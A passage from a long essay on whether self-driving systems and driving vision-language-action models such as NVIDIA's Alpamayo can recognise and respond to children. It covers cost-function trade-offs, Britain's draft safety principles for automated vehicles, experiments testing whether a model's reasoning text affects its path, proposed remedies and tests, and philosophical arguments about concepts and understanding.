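The discount for responsibility is more troubling where children are concerned. If a pedestrian breaks a traffic rule by running into the road, the planner gives less weight to the risk to that pedestrian, though the weight never falls to zero. One aim is to deter people who would step in front of an automated car because they know it will stop. A seven-year-old chasing a ball is not counting on the car to stop, but a planner that ignores age would apply the same discount. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that responsibility is hard to determine, and contrast a careless pedestrian with one who is running for his life. They left the discount out of their simulations because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Dropping the discount for all pedestrians would protect children without requiring the car to recognise them.

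Later work has extended the approach. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) observes that planners usually define risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle, and proposes one that can switch to minimising risk from any other road user's perspective. Gibea and Uszkai doubt that principles and calculations are enough. They want cars to have a functional version of Aristotle's phronesis, the practical wisdom that comes with experience, to handle everyday coordination with human drivers. *Goodness behind a wheel* studies how people judge behaviour in realistic traffic simulations, including low-stakes situations that research on dilemmas has neglected.

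### Dogs, strollers and bags

Some of the hardest cases for a cost function involve things that aren't clearly people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Mind Matters' *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…* (2019), lists several that human drivers handle without much thought. They drive over a torn paper bag but swerve around broken glass, and they stop for a dog but keep going towards pigeons, which will fly away.

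The pigeons differ from the dog mainly in the probability of a collision. For the dog, somebody has to choose a severity. The German commission ranks human safety above animals, and highly developed animals above simple property damage. That ranking is clear when the harms are certain, but less clear when they are only possible. Suppose braking hard with a car close behind has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash with a severity of 50 million seconds, which gives an expected severity of 5,000 seconds. With an empty road behind, the chance might be one in a million and the expected severity 50 seconds. If hitting the dog has a severity of 1,000 seconds, the car should brake hard only on the empty road. If human safety had absolute priority over animals, the car could never brake hard for a dog, because the risk to people is never quite zero.

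A stroller matters because a baby may be inside. When someone is pushing it, the car has to avoid that person anyway, so it makes little difference whether the stroller is empty. The decision is harder when a stroller rolls into the road by itself and the car can't stop and can avoid it only by steering into a parked vehicle. Suppose the penalty for hitting the vehicle is 1.5 million seconds, including the risk to passengers, and the penalty for hitting an occupied stroller is 500 million. The car should steer into the vehicle if the chance of a baby inside the stroller is above 0.3 per cent. Acting on the most likely label would be a mistake, as it would be with a figure who is probably an adult but may be a child. The public benchmarks give little help because they don't separate occupied strollers from empty ones.

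A bag in the road is an extreme case of the same reasoning. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it contains a kitten, and hitting a kitten is as severe as hitting the dog, the expected penalty is a tenth of a second, and the car might as well drive over it. If the bag twitches when there is no wind, the chance might rise to 10 per cent and the penalty to 100 seconds, which easily justifies slowing down and going round. But even a one in ten million chance of a baby inside would add 50 seconds to the penalty for every bag. No detector can reliably estimate such a small probability, so the car's behaviour would depend on something close to a guess.

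Human drivers mostly avoid the problem by taking small precautions. They steer slightly to one side of a bag when the next lane is clear, and they don't brake hard for it on a motorway. A planner can do the same if it compares actions instead of first deciding what the bag is. Designers also need to set a threshold below which the planner ignores a possibility. Otherwise the car may stop for everything, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the freezing robot problem.

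### What British law requires

A legislature can set a standard for the driving and leave the costs and weights to engineers. Britain did this in the Automated Vehicles Act, which received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The Act requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that the roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

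The Department for Transport asked for evidence between June and September 2025 and published a draft of the principles on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at that of a careful and competent driver. The department considers this higher than the average driver's standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Some respondents wanted a stricter standard, but the department found no agreed way to define or measure one. A planned United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same phrase and may come into force in early 2027.

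The draft describes careful and competent driving in terms of behaviour and sets no numerical target for collisions. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle has met such a target. Of the ten principles, the third requires vehicles to predict hazards as well as detect them, so reacting quickly to a child who has already emerged would not be enough. The seventh requires vehicles to be considerate around people at greater risk, and names children, older adults and disabled people. The tenth requires any human driving data used to be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey the traffic rules, which partly guards against a network learning to speed.

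The sixth principle is that vehicles should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This would rule out a fleet that made adults safer and children less safe, but perhaps not one that halved the risk to adults and cut the risk to children by only a tenth. That could happen if the fleet's detectors missed children more often than adults.

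The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The draft does not specify how considerate a vehicle must be around children or how an examiner would measure this. One way to measure it would be to swap an adult for a child at the kerb, as in the behavioural test.

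## Vision-language models: from knowing about children to driving accordingly

Any recent vision-language model has learned enough from text to explain why drivers slow down near a school. This knowledge helps the boy at the kerb only if the model connects it to him in the camera image, and that connection changes the car's path early enough for the car to slow down gradually.

### How an image becomes a path

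The best-documented models of this kind are NVIDIA's Alpamayo vision-language-action models. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a version that generates written reasoning before it outputs a path.

The model takes in recent camera images and a record of the car's motion. A vision encoder cuts each image into patches and converts them into tokens, lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. In the paper's example, an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, so each token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels.

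This gives a coarse view of a small boy. NVIDIA's main tests used two front cameras, with 120-degree and 30-degree fields of view. At that image size, a child 1.2 metres tall and 30 metres ahead would be under ten pixels tall in the wide view and a little over 30 in the narrow one. A handful of tokens would have to encode his age, gaze and posture. More pixels would help, but they produce more tokens, which take longer to process.

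The language model then generates a reasoning trace, usually a sentence or two giving a driving decision and its cause, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is entering a crosswalk. Engineers can also train a version that skips the trace.

Finally, a separate network, the decoder, outputs the path. It starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into 64 pairs of values, each giving the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path for a tenth of a second. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that every layer of the decoder can use the values that the matching layer of the language model has stored for all the input images and text. The boy's image can therefore affect the path without any words about him, and a sentence about him may have no effect.

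### What the training rewards

NVIDIA started from Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world. It first trained the model to predict the paths human drivers take, drawing on a collection of 80,000 hours of driving. It then trained the model on 700,000 video segments, each pairing a path with a reasoning trace. Human annotators were to supply or check about a tenth of the traces, and models such as GPT-5 generated the rest.

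The labelling rules may have filtered out some of the knowledge that matters near a school. Each trace had to name a decision from a fixed list of 15, such as yielding, following the car ahead or changing lane. None clearly covers easing off because a child might come out from between parked cars. The rules also gave priority to immediate causes over background conditions. NVIDIA criticised older datasets for vague advice such as being cautious and watching out, reasonably, since such advice doesn't determine a path. But a driver who slows for a school queue is acting on a background condition, and "be cautious" fairly describes the decision.

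The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model generates several outputs for one scene, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. NVIDIA tried different combinations of rewards on a small version of the model:

| Rewards used | Reasoning score, out of 5 | Consistency of path with stated decision, out of 1 | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
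| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded a model for good explanations, the explanations improved but the driving became less consistent with them. NVIDIA corrected this only by adding a separate reward for consistency, and close encounters fell substantially only when it rewarded safety as well.

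Models that generated reasoning also predicted human paths more accurately than models that didn't. In difficult scenes the error fell from 0.99 to 0.87 metres, measured on the best of six predicted paths. Results were less clear when the model controlled a simulated car in 75 hard scenarios. It left the road in 11 per cent of runs, down from 17 per cent, and had close encounters in 3 per cent, down from 4 per cent. NVIDIA describes the fall in close encounters as a 25 per cent reduction, but each figure has an uncertainty of two or three percentage points.

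Two newer versions followed in 2026. The first, dated 19 March, was trained with reinforcement learning (NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B*, 2026). In June NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 32 billion parameters, about three times as many, and takes in views from all round the car (NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*). It scores 79.2 on LingoQA, a test of questions about driving scenes, and NVIDIA ranks it first among 37 models. The language model inside Alpamayo-R1 scored 66.2. Knowledge about driving scenes is clearly improving, but LingoQA doesn't measure whether that knowledge changes the car's path.

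### Answers that don't need the picture

A model can give a sensible answer about a road without using the image, because most roads are alike. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, which tests for this with 20,498 questions about 19,200 frames. The benchmark has 17 settings, including clean images, degraded images and no image. A model that relies on the image should do much worse without it.

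Models often continued to give plausible answers. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) points to one reason. "Going straight" is the right answer to about 78.6 per cent of the multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour, so a model could get that score by always choosing it, without using the image. As in the crossing benchmarks, this base rate makes the score a poor measure of grounding, but it doesn't show that a model ignores the image when the answer is less predictable.

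Editing the image is a better test. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took scenes in which a model had given an object as the reason for its decision, removed the object from the camera images, checked the edits by hand and ran the model again. They tested 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA, another driving model. The new reasoning no longer cited the missing object, which suggests that what these models write about particular objects depends on the picture.

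Working out what an object could do is harder for a model. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the objects visible in street scenes into three groups. "Active" objects affect the car's driving now, "dormant" objects could start to affect it within half a second, and "distractors" do neither. A pedestrian waiting beside a crosswalk is dormant. The boy at the kerb would be too, if a single step could put him in the car's way.

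The best of 13 models, a newer version of Cosmos-Reason, answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. The models' average accuracy was lowest on questions about dormant things, at 48.5 per cent. In their written reasoning, the models were worst at recognising what an outcome depended on, such as whether a pedestrian steps out.

Driving training seems to have made some models worse at this. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent, 34 points below the general model it was built on, while another driving model lost only about two points. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards used in training. Losses were smallest when the reward graded answers separately from paths. Part of Alpamayo's loss may be due to formatting, since answers that the scoring software couldn't read counted as wrong. Guessing in the right format would have scored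 higher than Alpamayo did.

### Categories like people's

Researchers can also test whether a network sorts objects as people do. In a common method, a person or a model looks at three objects and picks the odd one out. After enough trials, a statistical procedure can find a small set of dimensions that predict the choices, such as how animal-like or food-related an object is. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices from models, covering 1,854 objects, and reduced them to 66 dimensions. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret and grouped objects much as people do.

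Older image networks often gave the same labels as people but relied on different visual cues. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96 per cent of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, did so 22 per cent of the time. A network like that might recognise children in ordinary clothes but fail to recognise the one in the padded dinosaur costume.

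More human-like categories should therefore help with unusual cases. But the odd-one-out task measures only which things a model treats as similar. Given a child, an adult and a traffic cone, people and models would presumably both pick the cone as the odd one out, and that choice doesn't affect a car's speed. In Brandom's terms, the task tests the circumstances in which a concept applies but few of its consequences. A model could also match people on average across nearly 2,000 objects and still differ from them on the few that matter most on a road.

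### Changing the reasons and watching the path

When a driving model generates "slow down for the child" and the car slows down, the sentence may not have caused the slowing. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the reasoning as "correctly reflected in the trajectory generation". Manalu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affects the path by keeping the images fixed, altering the model's own reasoning and letting it output a new path. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase to exclude sensitivity to wording alone. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras.

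| Change | AutoVLA: average shift in path, metres | Alpamayo-R1: average shift, metres | Alpamayo-1.5: average shift, metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning deleted | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Reasoning replaced with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision rewritten to a different one | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

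AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text meant. Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to the meaning, perhaps because it was trained with reinforcement learning, unlike the tested version of Alpamayo-R1. Even so, its largest response was about a fifth as large as the effect of blanking the cameras.

A small response to altered text isn't necessarily dangerous. Blanking the cameras removes the road from view, so it sets a very high standard for comparison. And if the altered text describes the path as clear while the cameras show someone in the crosswalk, the car ought to follow the cameras. But the result limits how far an investigator can trust the text as an explanation, and it means that a correct sentence about a child is weak evidence that the car will slow for a child.

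Manalu and colleagues also compared each model's unedited reasoning with the path the model produced alongside it. When AutoVLA's reasoning called for going left or right, the path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5 the figure was 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo, whose decisions include small nudges within a lane. If the road bends to the right, a car can nudge left around a parked van and still end up to the right of where it started. AutoVLA's path usually agreed with its text but moved little when the text changed, so the image and the driving instruction probably determine both.

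Chembu and colleagues found no clear relation between how well a model answered causal questions and how accurately it predicted a driver's path. The correlation across 13 models was −0.1, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. When they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory instructions in a single scene, its path did not change, but the larger experiment found an effect on average.

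### Removing the pedestrian

For a pedestrian, whether the car responds matters more than the text. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with six published driving models, including AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5. They erased the pedestrian from images of 246 scenes from Singapore in which a pedestrian was near the car's path, and compared the planned path before and after. They also made a version with night-style lighting, which should have left the path much the same.

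The recorded cars were mostly stationary, so the team reran the scenes with the models' speed input set to 9 and 18 mph. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where that person would be. The team counted a new path as avoidance if it shifted by at least half a metre on average and left at least half a metre more room. Putting the pedestrian back produced avoidance in 15 of the 787 cases, or 1.9 per cent. At the recorded speeds, the lighting change moved every model's average plan further than the pedestrian did.

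The shifts also often went the wrong way. Of the 121 plans at the recorded speeds that shifted by at least half a metre, 43 left the pedestrian clearly more room and 42 left clearly less. A related measure of how much safer a plan becomes when the pedestrian is visible runs from −1 to 1. The human drivers' recorded paths scored 0.57 on it, and the best model scored 0.10.

These figures probably exaggerate the failure. The models received a false speed along with images from a mostly stationary car. Each produced a single plan covering two and a half seconds and could not correct it as the pedestrian came closer. One of the six had trained only in a simulator. In the example scenes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), by contrast, adding a pedestrian, a stop sign or a red light to an image shortened the planned path or added braking. But in *ExceptionDrive*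 (2026), which inserts hazards into real scenes, some planners kept almost the same path and drove into the danger, while others moved the wrong way or not far enough.

Published models sometimes respond to a pedestrian, but often don't respond enough. None of these experiments replaced an adult with a child, but a model that barely reacts to a person is unlikely to respond appropriately to the difference between the two.

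### Fast and slow systems

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to go from images to a path on a powerful NVIDIA processor, compared with 29 milliseconds without reasoning. A car at 25 mph travels 1.1 metres in 99 milliseconds and 0.3 metres in 29. The difference is modest because the reasoning trace has only about 40 tokens. At the same rate, a 400-token trace would take 0.7 seconds, in which the car would travel nearly eight metres, and the girl in Santa Monica was probably visible for only about 0.8 seconds. The small models tested on PotentialRiskQA took even longer.

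Waymo has tried a design close to Alpamayo's in EMMA, a research model based on Google's Gemini that Vanhoucke outlines in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*. It takes in images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's past motion, and outputs the points the car should drive through. The system in Waymo's cars adds the faster sensor fusion encoder described earlier. Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car. Waymo also told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that purely end-to-end systems had not met its safety bar at the scale it operates.

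Waymo divides the work between a fast encoder and a slower vision-language model, which supplies "hints" about the meaning of what the car sees, such as a police officer's hand signals at a crash. On a school street, a hint could lower the car's approach speed well before any child ran out, and the encoder would handle emergencies. Waymo hasn't published how much a hint can change the speed, or how often its cars slow down because of one.

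A hint also has to be in a form the planner can use. In *Vision and Language*, Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) gave a planner summaries of the whole scene from two general image models, one of them trained on captioned pictures. The planner's average error over three seconds rose from 1.42 to 2.01 metres, and its score from human raters fell, including in scenes with pedestrians. A summary of the whole scene may include the fact that children are present but not where they are, and a planner needs both.

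Explicit instructions worked better in one respect. A different planner made far fewer absurd plans when Greer and colleagues gave it instructions a passenger might give, such as to stop before the crosswalk. When about twenty of the worst scenes were excluded, the best-worded instructions reduced the average error by 5 per cent, but typical ones slightly increased it. The annotators had also written the instructions after seeing what the human driver did, so each one revealed part of the answer, whereas a car on the road would have to produce the instruction itself.

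### Five ways to close the gap

Engineers and regulators have several remedies available, and each addresses a different failure.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| More training data on children | The system misses a child or takes one for an adult | No published experiment isolates the effect |
| Simulated rare scenes | The car doesn't slow for a blocked view | Luo and colleagues' two models avoided predicted collisions about twice as often after training |
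| Rewards for slowing early | The model has the knowledge but the path doesn't reflect it | A general safety reward cut Alpamayo-R1's close encounters from 6.2 to 3.7 per cent |
| Rules by place and time | The system can't infer danger from the setting | Calculations for single crashes, but no published comparison of fleets |
| Restricted operation | Any of these | Certain to prevent crashes on the trips it rules out; effect on total harm unmeasured |

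Collecting more driving data may not help much. When NVIDIA increased Alpamayo's training set from 500,000 video segments to two million, the average error fell only from 0.880 to 0.874 metres. The amount of training stayed the same, which may hide part of the benefit. An average over all driving would also barely change if the model improved around children, so collecting more pictures of children in particular could still help.

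Whether a car is rewarded for slowing early depends on what happens in the simulation. In NVIDIA's simulated tests of Alpamayo-R1, pedestrians followed their recorded movements. If no child ran out in the recording, none runs out in the simulation, and the car is not penalized for passing a row of parked vans at full speed. NVIDIA's newer training system, AlpaGym, includes road users that react to the car, and NVIDIA (2026) has also announced OmniDreams, a tool for generating rare scenes. These tools make it possible to simulate events missing from the recordings, such as a child running out.

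A simulation has to stage children running into the road more often than they really do, or the model will see too few examples to learn from. Suppose a child runs out once in every 100,000 times a car passes a van. If engineers stage this in one run out of ten, they make it 10,000 times too common, and the model will learn to crawl past every van. They can correct for this by dividing the penalty in the staged runs by 10,000, so that the average penalty for speed is right again. But they then need to estimate how often children really run out at a given place and time.

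A company could instead use a rule, which needs no such learning. For example, it could limit its cars to 15 mph within 200 metres of a school at drop-off time, which would add about 12 seconds to a journey otherwise driven at 25 mph. On the earlier estimate, this limit would have been just enough to prevent the Santa Monica collision. Because the rule depends only on place and time, it would work even if the car had no concept of a school, but it would do nothing at the Saturday fair. Engineers can also write rules for different groups of pedestrians. *VLM-VPI* (2026) describes a system that classifies each pedestrian as a child, an adult or a senior and adjusts its braking to the risks of that group. Such rules could also work at the fair, provided the system classifies pedestrians correctly.

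Keeping driverless cars away from schools at certain hours is the surest way to prevent them from hitting children there. A person may then drive the same trip instead, so the effect on children depends on how safely that person drives.

Rules probably offer the quickest gains, because companies can introduce them now and check that the cars follow them. Simulation with matched controls has the best experimental support among the methods that could also work in unfamiliar places.

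### Swapping an adult for a child

The behavioural test can show whether any of these remedies has given a car the concept "child". It mainly measures the car's speed and its distance from the kerb just before it reaches the person. The person stays still throughout, because if they ran out, the test would mostly measure braking.

The test should include an adult and a child of the same height. The invented speeds below show how this pair and a few other scenes would separate three cars:

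| Person at the kerb | Car A, mph | Car B, mph | Car C, mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 1.75 metres tall | 15 | 23 | 23 |
| Adult, 1.4 metres tall | 15 | 17 | 22 |
| Child, 1.4 metres tall | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Same child in a different coat | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Same child, holding a parent's hand | 15 | 17 | 20 |

Car A is cautious with everyone. Car B slows for short people, so someone who tested it on only the first and third rows would wrongly conclude that it responds to children. Car C distinguishes the child from an adult of the same height and takes the parent's hand into account. It would still have to do both in unfamiliar places, such as the Saturday fair.

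The work of Yang and colleagues suggests three precautions. Testers should record the direction of every change, because moving towards a child is also a response. They should measure how much the driving varies when something irrelevant changes, such as a coat or the light, and count only a larger difference as a response to the child. They should also have the car drive through the whole scene, on a track or in a simulation that reacts to it, since a single planned path doesn't show whether the car would have slowed a moment later.

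The number of runs need not be large. If the speed difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of 2 mph, about 32 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 1 mph. Subtler comparisons, such as the effect of the parent's hand, would need more pairs.

If the car also generates a reasoning trace, testers can use it to help locate a failure. If the trace mentions a child but the speed stays the same, this suggests that the reasoning and the path are disconnected. If neither the trace nor the speed changes, the car may not have distinguished the child from the adult. If the speed changes but the trace doesn't, the car has responded to the child or to something associated with being a child.

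## Does safe driving require understanding? The argument and the road record

A car that passed the behavioural test would slow for a child but not for an adult of the same height, even in places it had never seen. Some critics of driverless cars think that no system trained on examples could do this, and that such systems therefore can't drive safely. Their argument, assembled here from several writers, has three premises and a conclusion:

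1. Open roads present situations that nobody foresaw.
2. Handling those situations safely requires a grasp of concepts such as "child", and not only recognition.
3. Systems trained on examples cannot acquire that grasp.
4. So these systems cannot drive safely.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises show at most that a trained system will fail in situations nobody foresaw, and it could still be safer than human drivers overall if those situations cause few crashes. Suppose a car has a tenth as many injury crashes as human drivers in familiar situations but ten times as many in unforeseen ones. If a share *s* of human drivers' injury crashes happen in unforeseen situations, the car's total is 0.1(1 − *s*) + 10*s* times theirs. The car therefore has fewer injury crashes overall as long as *s* is less than about 9 per cent.

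"Safely" can also mean several things. A car might have to be safer than the average driver, or as safe as the careful and competent driver in the British draft principles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants them to do more than beat the average driver. He told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that human drivers are a reasonable starting point, but that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

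### Situations nobody foresaw

In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, a post from August 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the world is too messy to list every odd thing that can happen on a road. One of his examples is a parade. A driver who has hardly ever seen one can still work out that a lot of people are coming and that it is best to stop for a while, but a system that depends on similar past cases may not have any.

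In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks collected cases from his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where one stopped vehicle can block a narrow one-way street. What the driver behind should do depends on why the vehicle has stopped. A soft toot usually moves a driver who is texting, but it would be rude outside a home for the elderly, where someone may be helping a frail passenger out of a car. Turning off at the first side street makes sense behind a rubbish truck, which will stop again every few yards, but not behind a delivery van, which probably won't.

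A car can get through many of these situations without understanding them. It can wait behind any stopped vehicle, whatever the reason, though this causes some delay. It can also call for remote assistance, and a Level 4 car can stay out of areas its makers consider too difficult. But stopping can cause harm. Marcus describes ten driverless cars that lost contact with their control centre and stalled in the middle of a busy street.

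Events that are rare for one driver are also fairly common for a fleet. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost 350 times as far. If an ordinary driver meets some event once in a lifetime, the fleet has probably met it hundreds of times.

The first premise is still true, because some events are too rare for even a fleet to encounter, and familiar things appear in new arrangements. Construction zones are expected, yet Waymo's cars entered another one in November 2026, after the company had updated the software to recognise them better. California's motor vehicle department cited "recurring incursions" when it banned the cars from freeways, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Each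 closure has its own layout of cones, signs and workers, so a company can prepare for closures in general and its cars can still misread a particular one.

### Reckoning, judgment and competence

The second premise needs an account of what a car must have beyond recognition. Brian Cantwell Smith, who required a system to be answerable to the world, gave one in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, which distinguishes reckoning from judgment. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes his definitions. A system that only reckons manipulates representations without understanding what they are about. A system with judgment knows the difference between appearance and reality, and it "defers" to the world, which means that when its representation doesn't match the world, it takes the representation to be wrong.

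Smith gives the example of a computer instructed to copy a file to the USB stick in a certain slot. If someone swaps the stick just beforehand, the computer copies the file to the wrong one, because it can't distinguish a particular stick from "whatever is in the slot". The Cruise car in San Francisco made a comparable mistake when its software stopped representing the woman it had just been tracking, although she still had to be somewhere.

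Smith also thought that a system with judgment must care whether it is right. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his friend for over 30 years, agrees. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a talk given after his death, she says that today's chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake. She connects this with how people handle new situations. In her view, they can work out what to do because they are engaged with the world and can conceptualise it and themselves in it, which AI can't yet do reliably. She quotes one of Smith's two great fears, that people would rely on reckoning in situations that call for judgment.

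A car could meet one of Smith's two requirements, checking its representations against the world, without meeting the other, which is caring. Checking affects behaviour, and engineers can build some of it. For example, they can make a car treat an unexplained bump as evidence that its model of the scene is missing something. If the checking were good enough, it is hard to see how caring would make a woman under the car any safer.

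A defender of Smith could answer that caring keeps people checking when nobody has told them what to check. A driver who dreads hitting a child will look for reasons to doubt that the road is clear, including reasons no engineer thought of. That may well be true of people, but it doesn't follow that a machine needs the same motive. A high penalty for injuries also gives a planner a reason, in a thin sense, to slow down when its estimates are uncertain.

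Daniel Dennett argued for something close to the opposite of Smith's view, under the slogan "competence without comprehension". Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of one, because natural selection favoured behaviour that worked. Dennett gives another example in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). Human operators once ran lifts, following rules about matters such as overloading. Engineers then built equivalent rules into automatic lifts, which do the job without understanding any of it. Dennett held that comprehension comes in degrees and is itself made up of competences, so a system doesn't need a special extra ingredient to act well.

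But designers can foresee nearly everything that happens in a lift shaft, and according to the first premise they can't do so on a street. Dennett also helped to popularise the story of a digger wasp that leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes back for the cricket. Each time an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, reportedly dozens of times in a row. Later researchers pointed out that many wasps are less rigid than this. A trained driving system might work as smoothly as a lift on most streets and still fail like the wasp when something small has changed.

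The argument therefore depends largely on what "grasp" means. If it means passing the behavioural test, the second premise is nearly true by definition. The main exception is a car that drives so slowly everywhere that it doesn't need the concept. On this reading, the third premise is a claim about what training can make a system do, and experiments could refute it.

If "grasp" means Smith's judgment instead, the third premise is more plausible, since there is little reason to think training has produced a car that cares about anything. But the second premise becomes doubtful, because Dennett's examples show that complex tasks don't always require judgment. The argument works only if both premises are true when "grasp" has the same meaning in each.

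### What examples can and can't teach

The best defence of the third premise comes from a debate about much more powerful machines. Bill Hibbard had proposed training an AI to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then making happiness its goal. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that a superintelligent machine trained this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The training pictures would contain real smiles and frowns, and nothing in them would rule out counting the smiley faces as smiles.

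He illustrates the problem with a story that he admits may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, and it classified every photograph correctly, including 100 held back for testing. It then did no better than chance in the army's own tests. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

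Even in a simple case, many ways of separating children from other pedestrians can fit the same training data. If each pedestrian is described by four yes-or-no features (short, running, near a school and alone), there are 2⁴ = 16 kinds of pedestrian and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways of dividing them into "child" and "not child". If the training data include labelled examples of 12 of the 16 kinds, 2⁴ = 16 divisions still fit all the data and disagree only about the other four kinds. Yudkowsky puts the number of possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels at 2<sup>65,536</sup>, and the number of ways to divide them is 2 raised to that power.

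Which of these divisions a system learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to generalise in some ways and not others. A network trained mostly on pictures of children outside schools could learn "short person near a school". It would do well on similar test pictures but fail to recognise children at the Saturday fair.

Yudkowsky adds that the boundaries of human concepts often depend on human values, and that new cases can raise considerations that no training example contains. Suppose a child-sized humanoid robot steps into the road. Photographs taken before such robots existed can't show whether a car should steer into a parked van to avoid it.

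This is a strong objection to trusting a system because of its test scores, but it doesn't show that examples can never be enough. People also learn words from finite examples and face the same difficulty. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and the speaker's behaviour would fit all three. Yet most children learn what "rabbit" means without much trouble, probably in part because their biases resemble those of the people they learn from. Yudkowsky himself calls the problem unpatchable but not unsolvable.

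Machines might come to share enough of those biases. Kaj Sotala (2015) suggests in *Concept Safety* that there may be one best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task. If so, people and machines might arrive at similar concepts even if they learn them differently. Replying to a commenter, Sotala said this idea also assumes that the same organisation suits both brain cells and digital computers, which he thought was probably not literally true. He said it also assumes that the human brain organises data in close to the best way, which he found more plausible for combining sight with touch than for abstract mathematics.

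There is some evidence that human and machine vision converge. The commenter pointed out that the first stage of visual processing in the brain and the first layer of most machine vision systems learn similar filters. Changde Du and colleagues found that recent models sort objects into categories much as people do, which suggests that the similarity can extend well beyond edges and textures.

Convergence also depends on the task. A network trained to match human drivers' paths will distinguish children from short adults only as far as this improves its predictions. Since drivers seldom have to brake for a child, the distinction may improve its average score very little. Sotala proposed a more direct method, training an AI so that its internal concepts also match patterns in human brain activity.

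Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and machines need to share concepts before anyone can give a machine human values. They compare this with dividing juice between an adult and a young child. The child thinks a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. Both could want a fair division and still disagree about whether they had one. Similarly, a car whose designers want it to protect children will protect only what it classifies as a child.

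One of their examples of misaligned concepts is the Uber crash in Tempe, where they say the car killed a pedestrian because it did not understand the idea of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. That describes part of what went wrong, but it gives little support to the third premise. Uber's engineers had designed the system without allowing for people who cross outside crosswalks, so the crash doesn't show that training on examples would have failed to teach the car how people cross roads.

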